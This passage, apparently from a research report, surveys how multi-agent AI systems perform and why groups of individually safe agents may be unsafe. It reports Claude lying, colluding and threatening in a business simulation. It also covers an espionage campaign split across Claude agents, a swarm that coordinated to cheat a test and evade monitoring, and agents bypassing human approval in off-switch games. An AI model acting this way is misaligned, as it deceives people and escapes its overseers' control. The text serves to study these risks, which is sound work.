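The changes are relative to the single agent, so +81% in financial analysis means a rise from 35% to 63%. Across all tasks and designs, the average change was −0.3%.

The best and worst cases differ in how the steps depend on one another. In financial analysis, one agent can study the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and an orchestrator can then combine their findings. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps, each of which changes the materials left for the next. A lone agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and make the object in three steps. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, another check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third make the object.

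Exchanging messages also takes a lot of computing. The decentralised teams used 263% more computing than a single agent, the centralised teams 285% more and the hybrid teams 515% more. If every agent may write to every other, ten agents form 45 pairs and eighty form 3,160. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that token use grows with the square of the number of agents, while performance rises to a peak and then falls. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes a similar pattern, with early gains that coordination overhead later erodes. In a smaller test by Kim and colleagues with up to nine agents, teams on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

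Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tend not to help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is their best-supported result, but the table has exceptions. Decentralised teams did better than a single agent on office tasks, even though the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. Centralised teams did badly on command-line tasks, where a single agent succeeded only 34% of the time. In the peer-reviewed version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), they call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". Six sets of tasks are a small basis for a general law, and in two of them each combination of model and design attempted only 20 tasks.

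The study's figure of 17.2 for error amplification in independent teams is an estimate of extra work in the agents' logs. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification factors were only about 1.1 to 1.3. The independent design is also a poor test of repeated attempts, because the software joined the agents' answers without checking them or taking a vote.

Programming shows how much of a group's lost performance comes from poor teamwork. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same program. The agents worked on separate machines, could message each other, and succeeded only if their merged code passed the tests for both features. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that built both features. Messages reduced conflicts between the edits but didn't raise the success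 rate. Agents ignored direct questions, broke promises and made claims about their code that their partners couldn't verify.

Better organisation closed this gap in a later test. CooperBench (2026) reports a success rate of 56% for one agent and 51% for a pair that shared code through ordinary version-control software. A team with a leader, a shared task list and a common scratchpad reached 61%. The team took longer, however, with a median of 4 minutes 23 seconds per task against 3 minutes 50 seconds for the lone agent.

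These were teams of a few agents with a narrow task. In Anthropic's fantasy-game project, agents had to design a whole product, and they merged a smaller share of their proposed changes as groups grew from 10 to 80 agents. The share fell most steeply for the two oldest models. The finished games didn't run at human speed and had interfaces that people could hardly understand. In the security search, missing one flaw didn't affect the other findings, but in a game one agent's change to the map can break another's combat system.

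### Pooling what the members know

A group may hold all the facts it needs and still choose badly. Suppose four agents have to hire either Ana or Ben. All four know the same three points in Ben's favour, and each also knows one point in Ana's favour that the others don't. Without discussion, each agent sees three points for Ben and one for Ana, so all four vote for Ben. If they share everything, Ana wins by four points to three.

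In what psychologists call a hidden profile, the evidence that all members share points to the wrong answer, and the facts needed to correct it are divided among them. Anthropic gave such problems to groups of four agents, which discussed a hiring, investment or property decision before voting. Groups running Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups running other models did so in 17% to 36%, which is worse than a coin toss, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Condorcet's theorem implies that majority voting makes a group less accurate when each member is more likely to be wrong than right, and the shared evidence pushes members in that direction.

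Human groups make the same mistake. They discuss what everyone already knows, and people keep their private facts to themselves or drop them once a consensus forms. Some models also withhold information when they gain nothing by it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes groups of agents told to maximise the group's revenue, in a setting where helping carried no penalty. Groups running OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while groups running the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. A small reward for sharing helped the models that withheld information. For models that were willing but not very competent, explicit protocols roughly doubled performance.

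A group that shares freely must also cope with false information. Anthropic's test with a lying scout rewarded listeners that stopped trusting a scout once two others had contradicted it. The hidden-profile test rewards nearly the opposite behavior, because one agent alone has the decisive fact. Making agents more suspicious would therefore improve results on the first test and worsen them on the second. An agent needs a way to judge whether a particular dissenter is reliable, such as a record of past reports or evidence it can check.

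Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer a partial solution in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*. Agents publish short notes on finished work, with references to the earlier notes they used. Agents search this collection when they need something, and each search returns only a few results, with notes ranked higher if other agents have cited them often. The amount an agent reads per search thus stays the same as the group grows.

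Control runs separated the benefit of sharing knowledge from the benefit of making more attempts. Four agents running Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 55.1% on web research when they could read one another's notes, 46.8% when each could read only its own, and 38.0% without notes. About half of the improvement over having no notes therefore came from reading what other agents had written. In groups of eight, 24% of correct answers relied on a key document that the answering agent had never opened, compared with 9% in pairs.

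With this system, adding agents kept improving scores up to much larger group sizes than in the study by Kim and colleagues, at least on some tasks. The score on a search for contradictions planted in software manuals rose from 4.1% with one agent to 50.9% with 128. Groups that debated, or that all read one shared record, never scored above 7%. On mathematical proofs, most of the improvement came with the first 16 agents, and scores then levelled off just below 60%.

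The contradiction result calls for some caution because Qi and colleagues built the task to reward combined information and did not penalise false reports, so a larger group could gain by reporting more. They also let the total budget grow with the group, whereas Kim and colleagues held it fixed, so the two studies are compatible. Splitting a fixed budget among agents often hurts performance, but adding agents and budget together can keep improving it up to large group sizes if no agent has to read everything.

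### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

If groups can exceed their best members, a network might become generally intelligent before any single system does. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), calls this the patchwork AGI hypothesis and uses it to argue for safeguards on networks as well as on individual agents. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. The argument assumes that the agents have complementary skills, communicate easily and have an economic incentive to work together, and that the network as a whole has general ability.

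AI agents certainly have uneven skills. A model may reason at a doctoral level on one problem and make an embarrassing mistake on an easier one. Agents also differ in their tools and in their scaffolding, the software that guides a model through a task. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent searches for news and filings, another extracts the figures, and a third writes code to analyse them, while an orchestrator assembles the result. (They also cite a limit of under three hours on the software tasks most models can complete, which newer models have far exceeded.)

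Financial analysis was also where teams gained most in the study by Kim and colleagues. But those agents had the same tools and usually the same model, so the gain came from dividing the work and is weak evidence about complementary skills. When Kim and colleagues mixed models on web research, centralised teams did an average of 12.6 percentage points worse than teams using only the strong model. Decentralised teams gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members. However, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that mixed teams were less repetitive. Differences in access may matter more than differences in skill, since an agent with a company's files or the right software can do things that a cleverer agent without them cannot.

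Communication between agents is becoming easier to set up. Tomašev and colleagues point to shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to one another. They also expect AI collectives to need fewer layers of management than human organisations, because one coordinating agent could deal with every member directly. In the experiments, however, most of the hidden-profile groups chose wrongly even though they could exchange messages easily, and centralised teams in the Google and MIT study needed nearly four times the computing of a single agent. Standards help messages arrive, but they don't make an agent share the fact that matters or believe it when another agent shares it. The searchable notes of Qi and colleagues are better evidence for this premise, because they reduced how much each agent had to read.

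The economic premise is that the most capable model costs too much for most tasks. Companies will therefore buy cheaper specialists and the software to direct them, much as a firm doesn't have its most expensive lawyer file documents. Tomašev and colleagues add that adoption depends on the cost of connecting agents. If that cost stays high, the network will stay sparse and general intelligence will emerge later, if at all.

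Specialists may well be cheaper individually, but a team of them can cost more than one general agent. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a single agent achieved 67.7 successes per thousand tokens, compared with 23.9 for a decentralised team and 13.6 for a hybrid team. A company has little reason to pay for a team if one agent can already do the task. The incentive is stronger when the work divides well, when time matters more than tokens, or when a much cheaper model can do most of the job.

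The boldest premise is that these parts will add up to general ability. Tomašev and colleagues' test for this is whether a network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. None of the experiments here comes close to that. The groups did well on financial analysis, web research and searches through large bodies of text, but poorly on step-by-step planning. In the hidden-profile problems, one agent with all the facts could have replaced the group. Tomašev and colleagues also allow for people in the network, who might do physical work or supply expert knowledge while the agents set the objectives. This would make the test easier to pass, though they accept the result would be a patchwork AGI only in a weaker sense.

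Mythos 5 was much better than its predecessors at pooling facts, which suggests that groups of better models also perform better. But if the 45% threshold holds more widely, better models also shrink the set of tasks on which a group helps, because one agent can do more of them alone. A patchwork would come first only if enough tasks remained that were too hard for any single agent but could still be divided well among several.

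The change could also be hard to notice. Tomašev and colleagues think it might be gradual, or sudden if someone introduces a better way to distribute tasks. Qi and colleagues provide a small example of a sudden change. On web research with Qwen3.5-9B, sixteen agents that shared one record scored 26%, while eight agents with the searchable notes scored 60% at about the same cost. The model had not changed, so a safety test of the model alone would have found nothing new.

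## Why a group of safe systems may not be safe

A developer that tests a model alone learns how one agent behaves, but its customers may run that model in groups. The argument that such groups need tests of their own is short:

1. Developers judge safety member by member.
2. A group can have properties that no member has.
3. So safe members do not guarantee a safe group.

In this argument, an agent is safe if it follows its developer's rules when it works alone. The claim about group properties implies that a group of safe agents may be unsafe, provided that some of those properties are dangerous. Given the claim about testing, people may also fail to notice the danger in time. Logic alone can't establish how often groups of safe agents do harm.

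### Tests of one agent at a time

When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports the model's abilities and safety test results. In August 2026, Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, identified very few tests of groups of AI systems in these cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 had some basic tests of what groups can do, and the only other example was Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses.

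Instead of testing a group, a developer could send one agent messages from invented colleagues. Anderson accepts that this might, in theory, bring out the same bad behaviour. But the developer has to guess what the colleagues would write, and real groups are hard to predict. Few people writing test messages for the AI Village would have thought of a scavenger hunt across 24 time zones. A test with one agent also can't measure what many agents could achieve together.

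The few existing group tests have been useful. In Vending Bench Arena, Claude lied, joined illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to business-specific training and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. When it left that training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Developers mostly test systems one at a time, but they could test more of them in groups.

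Monitoring can also miss harm that is visible only across several agents. As far as Anderson knows, every current monitoring scheme examines each agent's records separately. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had used Claude agents in an espionage campaign. Each agent's part looked harmless, but the hackers had intended from the start for the parts to make up an attack.

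### A decision most members reject

In the GTG-1002 campaign, people supplied the harmful aim. A group can also go against its members' judgement when nobody intends harm. Philosophers call one such case the discursive dilemma, which is central to Christian List and Philip Pettit's work on group agents.

Suppose three of the accounting agents have to decide whether to send a payroll file to the bank. The company's rule is to release the file only if it is tested and authorised. The agents read the same records but interpret them differently:

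| | Is it tested? | Is it authorised? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the software counts votes on each condition and then applies the rule, it releases the file, because two agents classify the file as tested and two classify it as authorised. Yet two of the three agents would not release it. All three have applied the rule correctly to their own classifications.

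The counting rule belongs to the group, so no test of agent A, B or C would reveal it. The objection that the agents have done nothing wrong, and that the fault lies in how the software counts, therefore supports the premise. The company could instead have the agents vote on the release itself, which would stop this file. But the group's recorded answers would then contradict each other: the file is tested, it is authorised, and tested and authorised files may go out, yet the group refuses to send it. This could cause problems if later steps rely on those answers.

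The dilemma doesn't prove that groups decide worse. Suppose each agent judges each condition correctly 80% of the time and all their errors are independent.

| Who decides | Releases a tested but unauthorised file | Releases a file that meets both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 16% | 64% |
| Three agents, voting on each condition | 9% | 80% |
| Three agents, voting on release | 7% | 70% |
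| Three agents, all of whom must agree to release | 0.4% | 26% |

Even the method that overruled two agents wrongly releases and wrongly blocks fewer files than one agent alone. Requiring every agent's consent almost eliminates wrongful releases but also blocks most of the good files. These gains shrink if the agents are copies that misread the same record in the same way. Still, a group can be safer than its members, depending partly on the rule for combining their decisions, which none of them chose.

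### When a group counts as one agent

A group whose decisions differ from its members' can be easier to predict as a single unit. People treat groups this way when they say that a country wants cheaper oil or that a company is pursuing a new strategy. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) sets out when this is justified. List and Pettit had defined group agency by internal organisation, counting a group as an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it and a way to process both. Jørgensen and colleagues use only behaviour, counting a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does.

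The formal test compares two causal models, or descriptions of what affects what. The detailed model contains all the members, their choices and their aims. The simple model replaces them with one decision-maker. A translation between the models turns the members' actions into one group action, and changes that affect the members into changes that affect the decision-maker.

The researcher then makes a change, such as taxing something the members like, and calculates the result in two ways. One is to calculate how the members respond and translate their actions into a group action. The other is to translate the change first and then calculate how the single decision-maker responds. The simple model is valid if both calculations give the same outcomes with the same probabilities for every change that the translation covers. In symbols, if τ translates actions and ω translates changes, then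 τ(the members' actions after change y) must have the same probability distribution as the group's action after change ω(y).

In this simple model, the group is an agent if it always makes the choice that best serves some goal. Any behaviour would meet that definition if the goal rated every outcome equally, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes in at least some circumstances.

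Jørgensen and colleagues' simplest example is the actor-critic method, a common way to build programs that learn from rewards. The actor's goal is to choose actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic's goal is to predict the reward accurately. Neither has the reward itself as its goal, but the researchers prove, for a one-step version, that the pair is a valid single agent whose goal is the reward.

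Their simulation of five countries shows that a group can also be an agent to a greater or lesser degree. In it, 1,000 citizens vote on how much their countries pollute, each weighing pollution at home against the harm done by the world total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels with a model that treated each country as one agent. For comparison, they measured the error of predicting that pollution would stay at the old levels.

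| How a country decides | Error when each country is one agent | Error when predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, where voters pay for the effect of their vote on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under the first two rules, a country behaved much like a single agent, but when a random citizen decided, the one-agent model did worse than assuming no change. Jørgensen and colleagues offer this as a proof of concept, and it relies on a formula they chose for what a country wants. The model may also have done poorly on random choice partly because it is difficult to learn a translation for such an erratic rule. The discursive dilemma and the simulation still both suggest that how a group combines its members' choices affects what kind of group it is.

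In some cases the theory can rule out collective agency. If each member's strategy stays the same no matter how the rest of the system changes, and the simple model keeps all the information the members act on, the group can't be a non-trivial agent. Results like this matter for Eric Drexler's 2019 proposal to build many narrow AI services instead of one superintelligence. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that the proposal's safety depends on preventing the services from forming an unwanted collective agent. They do not yet have a general theory of when one will form.

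A group can also do harm without having a goal of its own. The two lamp shops' pricing agents each served a different owner, and customers still paid 16. *Institutional AI* calls this alignment drift, in which agents that look well-behaved individually settle into collusion that an audit of one agent can't detect. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, describe the same problem as a game between the people who design agents, where each design serves its owner but the combined result can be bad for everyone. They propose mediators that would change the group's incentives and leave the separate owners in place.

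### Agents that would wait for approval alone

Safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. It seems that a group of corrigible agents should be corrigible too. If each of ten agents will wait for approval, all ten should wait.

The standard model of correctability is the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. An agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide. If an action is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 10, acting yields 0 on average, the same as switching off. Waiting for a person who knows which will happen yields 5 on average, because that person allows the action only if it will gain 10. An agent that is unsure what people want therefore has a reason to wait.

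An agent has less reason to wait for a person who makes mistakes, because an agent that is confident enough may then expect a better result from acting on its own. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) calculate the limit for an agent whose beliefs about the value of its action follow a bell curve. Let μ be the value the agent expects, σ its uncertainty (the standard deviation) and β how erratic the person is. The agent waits if μ is between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β. When σ and β are both 1, it waits if the expected value is between −0.5 and 0.5.

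They then add another agent. A firm has two advertising campaigns, each controlled by one agent, and a marketing manager who can stop either. Each agent can launch its campaign without the manager's consent, wait for a decision, or scrap the campaign. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, so the result is 40% of what the first would earn alone plus 60% of what the second would earn. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. The first agent expects these results:

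| What the second agent does | First agent launches | First agent waits | First agent scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraps its campaign | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Waits | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Launches | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.48 |

If the second agent scraps its campaign, the first agent does best by waiting, so it is correctable on its own. In the other two rows, the first agent does best by launching. It expects the second campaign to lose money, and launching its own prevents the manager from running only the second, which might happen if it waited. The second agent is also correctable on its own, but once the first launches, the second expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting.

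Both agents therefore launch. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither can do better by changing its choice alone. Yet by their own estimates, both would do better if both waited, with expected values of 0.39 and 0.40 instead of −0.10 and 0.10.

The margins are small, partly because the example puts both agents close to the limit of 0.5. The differences are clearer in an example from an earlier version of the paper, in which Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for their governments, each gets 6, and if both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so both waiting and both acting are stable outcomes. The researchers classify this group as uncorrectable because one of its stable outcomes bypasses the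 humans. This is a strict definition, since the systems could also settle on waiting.

Correctability carries over to the group if the value of two actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values. In that case, the other agent's action doesn't affect whether an agent is better off waiting. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for two agents and extend it to any number, but they also show that it fails easily. An agent that expects a value of 0.4 from its campaign will wait, because that is below the limit. But if running both campaigns adds an extra 0.15, the agent's contribution when the other launches is 0.55, and it launches without asking. They therefore consider correctable groups the exception in their model.

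Real systems differ from this model, in which the agents choose at the same time, can't communicate, have fixed beliefs and answer to one person. Communication could help them agree to wait, though an agent could also use it to mislead the other. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) had already worked out what a defending agent must believe about the game and about human rationality to remain correctable against an adversary. Language models may not calculate expected values, so these results describe incentives and don't predict how Claude or GPT agents behave.

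A company could also make the manager's switch impossible to bypass, so that the campaign agents could not launch without consent. That would work, but the company would then be relying on the switch for safety, and it would have learned little from a test in which each agent was willing to wait.

### Companies made of agents

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, tested whether real models behave worse in groups. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, they gave the same tasks to one agent and to an organisation of agents running on the same model. In all twelve tasks, the most profitable answer conflicted with ethical behaviour.

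Ten tasks asked for a business plan, and the researchers based each on a large enforcement action by a different US federal agency. In one, a regional bank wants to grow and raise its profits. This task was based on the case of Countrywide Financial, which pursued the same aim through discriminatory lending and faced a $335 million settlement. The organisation was a consultancy of managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the single agent the same list of roles and asked it to imagine their discussion before writing its plan.

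The other two tasks were software projects for a project manager and a team of programmers. One was a news recommender that had to maximise views, using data in which false stories tended to get more views. The other was a system to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge. The researchers measured ethics by the share of false articles recommended and the share of sepsis cases missed. A language model scored the business plans' ethics from 1 to 7, using criteria adapted from Claude's constitution, and separately scored how well each plan served the client.

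With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations produced more effective work than single agents but scored lower on ethics. On the business plans, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on the seven-point scale. Part of this gap came from refusals, which received a perfect ethics score and were more common among single agents. Among plans that addressed the request, the gap was still 2.27 points. For the task of expanding a social media business, single agents averaged 6.53 for ethics and organisations averaged 3.41.

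A model that grades ethics might just give higher scores to cautious wording, so the researchers asked people to rate 74 of the plans by what would happen if someone carried them out. The raters weren't told which plans came from organisations. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave plans from single agents an average of 0.72 and plans from organisations 0.38, while the model's averages were 0.85 and 0.42. Both scored the organisations' plans lower, but the gap was somewhat smaller in the human ratings. The raters were crowdworkers with no special training in ethics.

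Some of the gap came from how the organisations divided their work. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did their part without mentioning any. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while 37 of 50 organisations relied on a language model alone. When the manager split the task into parts, any concern it didn't include in one of them tended to disappear.

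Objections also failed to spread. In the consultancies, colleagues ignored agents that raised ethical concerns and then stopped emailing them. When an agent works alone, its refusal ends the job, but in these organisations the others could carry on without it. In one run with the programmers, an agent proposed an evaluation script that would maximise misinformation, and the colleague reviewing the script approved it, although that colleague had written a more balanced method itself. Having a reviewer may even have made the agents less careful, since each could leave ethics to someone else. The researchers found that adding more review didn't close the gap.

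One objection is that Opus 4.1 wasn't safe enough to begin with, and that a better model would make a better organisation. Shen and colleagues tested this with Opus 4.5. The table shows the organisation's score minus the single agent's, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Task | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 | Business gap, Opus 4.1 | Business gap, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business plans | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
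| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

The objection is right for two of the three settings, where the ethics gap nearly closed and most of the organisation's business advantage disappeared. In the third, the news task, the new model improved single agents and organisations equally, so the gap stayed the same. Even in that task, an organisation on Opus 4.5 scored about 0.07 higher on ethics than a single agent on Opus 4.1. A better model can therefore matter more than the choice between one agent and several, but it doesn't reliably remove the difference between them.

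The result also depends on who made the model. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a gap as large as Opus 4.1's, but OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in an organisation. GPT-5-mini had trouble following basic instructions, such as how to format an email, so its organisations were much less effective than its single agents. When the researchers graded these models by OpenAI's published rules, single agents did better than organisations in only some scenarios.

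Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents with different structures, roles and connections, and none of these features had a strong effect. The agents' instructions about ethics mattered more. When the researchers told fewer agents to ignore ethics, the consultancies produced more ethical but less profitable plans.

### Whether an unsafe group proves an unsafe member

Someone could still argue that none of these agents were safe, because an agent that helps to write a harmful plan has done something wrong even if it supplied only the cost estimates. On this view, a safe agent considers what its work is for, and a group of such agents would be safe.

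This is fair for some of the agents in Shen and colleagues' organisations. The reviewer of the evaluation script had enough information to object, and better training might have led it to do so. But an intern that runs a web search may see only the search. If it had to be sure nobody would misuse the answer, it would have to refuse a lot of ordinary work. In the cable example, each system could know everything about its own action and still need to predict the other's.

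Under the objection's stricter definition, an agent is safe only if its contribution is harmless in every group it might join. This preserves the principle that safe members make a safe group. But developers can't establish that an agent meets the definition by watching it work alone, so they can no longer judge members one by one.

When a group of agents behaves badly, the fault may lie in the group itself, or its members may simply behave worse in company, as people sometimes do. Anderson considers both possible for the July 2026 attack. Contact with the others may have made each agent worse, or the swarm may have been an agent less aligned than its members. The remedy depends on which is true. If company changes the members, developers can train agents to resist bad influence, but a faulty counting rule needs to be replaced. In both cases, testing an agent by itself would miss the problem.

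### Whether swarms become more ambitious

If groups can have goals of their own, those goals might also grow. Anderson claims that rogue swarms, which act against their operators' wishes, will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that formed them. The claim doesn't cover groups that a company assembles for a job, such as the ten accounting agents. Anderson bases it on how rogue swarms form, how their goals drift and which swarms survive.

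An agent with an ambitious goal needs more computing power, skill and access than it has, so it has more reason to recruit others. In the July attack, agents seem to have looked for one another mainly after getting stuck, which fits this account. But they were stuck on a test, and an agent may need help just because a modest task is hard. Swarms would be more ambitious than other agents only if their members recruited help because their goals were ambitious. Anderson expects that as models improve, agents will get stuck mostly on ambitious goals.

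Goals may also drift once a swarm exists. If an agent happens to acquire a more ambitious goal, it has more reason to seek influence over other agents, so that goal may spread further. Anderson calls this argument more speculative and concedes that the July swarm kept to its unambitious aim of getting the answers to its test. It is also unclear whether ambitious goals would spread because they are more persuasive or only because agents promote them more often.

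When a monitoring team or an accident breaks up swarms, it selects for those that hide well and re-form quickly. Anderson infers that the surviving swarms will also be more ambitious, but this is doubtful, since a swarm could persistently pursue a trivial goal. When OpenAI cleared the July agents' message board without noticing what it was, the agents eventually set it up again, but their aim was no more ambitious than before. Anderson adds that records of such incidents may enter the training data of later models and make swarms more likely, though he doesn't expect a large effect.

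Drift and selection both take time, so the risk from a rogue swarm depends heavily on how long it can last. In a post on how swarms could add to the risk of an AI takeover, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research says it expects AI companies mostly to succeed, in the near term, at improving their security enough to keep unsanctioned coordination (cooperation that operators didn't intend or tried to stop) from persisting. It warns that the size of the takeover risk depends on their success.

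## Whether a network can break codes that one machine cannot

A rogue swarm would be harder to stop if it could read encrypted messages or forge the signatures that protect software updates. The ten accounting agents face a smaller version of this problem with the encrypted payroll file. If none of them finds the key in an old settings file, they have to break the cipher. They can try keys, or they can look for a mathematical weakness that lets them skip most of the keys. Extra machines speed up a key search by an amount that is easy to calculate. It is less clear how much extra agents help find a weakness, though two results from July 2026 give some evidence.

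### Trying every key

A key of k bits is a string of k zeros and ones, so there are 2^k possible keys. An attacker who tries them in turn tests half of them on average. No test depends on another, so N machines can divide the list equally, with 2^k / N keys each.

That number equals 2^(k − log2 N), so N machines in effect shorten the key by log2(N) bits. Two machines remove one bit, a thousand remove about 10, and a million remove about 20.

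Removing a few bits was enough to defeat the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the 56-bit cipher that the US government adopted in 1977. In January 1999, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined its purpose-built DES machine to nearly 100,000 computers lent by volunteers to a project called distributed.net. Together they found a DES key in 22 hours and 15 minutes. They were also a little lucky, because trying every key at their top speed of about 245 billion keys a second would have taken nearly three and a half days.

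Modern ciphers have keys of at least 128 bits. That is only 72 bits more than DES, but it means about 5 billion trillion times as many keys. A machine that tested 10^18 keys a second, four million times as fast as the 1999 search, would get through every DES key in under a tenth of a second. For a 128-bit key, it would need about 5 trillion years on average. More machines of the same speed would help as follows:

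| Machines | Bits removed | Average time to find a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 trillion years |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5.4 billion years |
| 1 million | 20 | 5.4 million years |
| 1 billion | 30 | 5,400 years |

The defender has the easier job because lengthening a key takes hardly any extra computing, while each added bit doubles the number of machines the attacker needs. A key that is 20 bits longer offsets the advantage of using a million machines.

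Intelligence makes almost no difference to this kind of search, because testing a key takes no judgement. A language model would be a very slow way to do it. The agents could write the search program and find computers to run it on, perhaps by breaking into other people's, but the number of keys to test would stay the same.

All of this assumes a random key. A secret is much weaker if an attacker can work it out from information they can find. In the Hugging Face attack, agents recomputed some of the flags, the secret strings that prove a test has a solution.

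### The volunteers who factored RSA-129

Some codes can be broken without trying every possible key. RSA, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in 1977, relies on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers that multiply to give a large public number. That year, *Scientific American* printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, now known as RSA-129, and an estimate that factoring the number would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1993 and 1994, about 600 volunteers ran a factoring program on some 1,600 computers and sent in their results over the internet. After eight months they had the factors, and the message could be read.

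Their method, the quadratic sieve, can combine partial results from different machines. It looks for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the number to be factored. If that number is 1649, for example, the square of 41 leaves a remainder of 32, and the square of 43 leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, the square of 80. So the square of 41 × 43 and the square of 80 leave the same remainder. The product 41 × 43 itself leaves 114, and the largest number that divides both 114 − 80 and 1649 is 17, so 1649 factors into 17 × 97.

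One volunteer could have found the result for 41 and another the result for 43, and neither result would have been useful alone. For RSA-129, the volunteers gathered millions of such results. Working out which ones to combine was hard to split among computers over the internet, so a single supercomputer did that part in about two days.

The number of computers explains only a small part of the success. Going from an estimated 40 quadrillion years to eight months takes about 56 halvings, and using 1,600 computers accounts for fewer than 11 of them. The rest came from better methods, faster computers and the roughness of the original estimate.

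### A missing symmetry in HAWK

If better methods matter more than the number of machines, a network of AI agents would be most dangerous to ciphers when the agents do mathematical research together. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that agents running on Claude Mythos Preview developed, one on the signature scheme HAWK and one on a weakened version of a widely used cipher.

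A signature scheme lets the owner of a secret key sign a message so that anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Anyone who works out the secret key can forge signatures. HAWK is a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break RSA. In May 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, kept HAWK in its competition for new signature standards (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026).

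HAWK hides a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions. The designers start from the simplest grid, in which every coordinate is a whole number. The secret key is a set of vectors that generates this grid. The public key gives the lengths of those vectors and the angles between them, but not the vectors themselves. To forge signatures, an attacker has to recover an equivalent set.

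In *HAWK* (2025), the Dutch mathematicians Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already proved that an attacker who knew an extra symmetry of the hidden grid could at least halve HAWK's bits of security. But they had no way to get such a symmetry from the public key.

The Mythos agents found the missing symmetry, and *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) explains how it works. HAWK's arithmetic uses a special number, ζ (zeta), and the rules of that arithmetic still hold when every ζ is replaced with −ζ. If B is the secret key and τ(B) is the key after this replacement, then the matrix B⁻¹τ(B) describes how the two differ and supplies the symmetry.

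The attacker can't calculate this matrix directly, because that would require B, but can use the public key alone to write down equations that the matrix satisfies. The solutions to these equations form a new lattice with half as many dimensions as the original, and the matrix is one of its shortest vectors, meaning one of the points closest to the centre. The attacker searches this smaller lattice for its shortest vectors and uses the right one to recover a key that can sign in place of the original. Earlier attacks of this type relied on a different symmetry, complex conjugation, which leaves a larger lattice to search.

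The number in each version's name is half the number of dimensions in its hidden grid. The slowest part of the attack is finding a shortest vector. The table shows the dimension in which the attacker must do this and the estimated work for the whole attack.

| Version | Dimension before | Dimension after | Work before | Work after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 | 129 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
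| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

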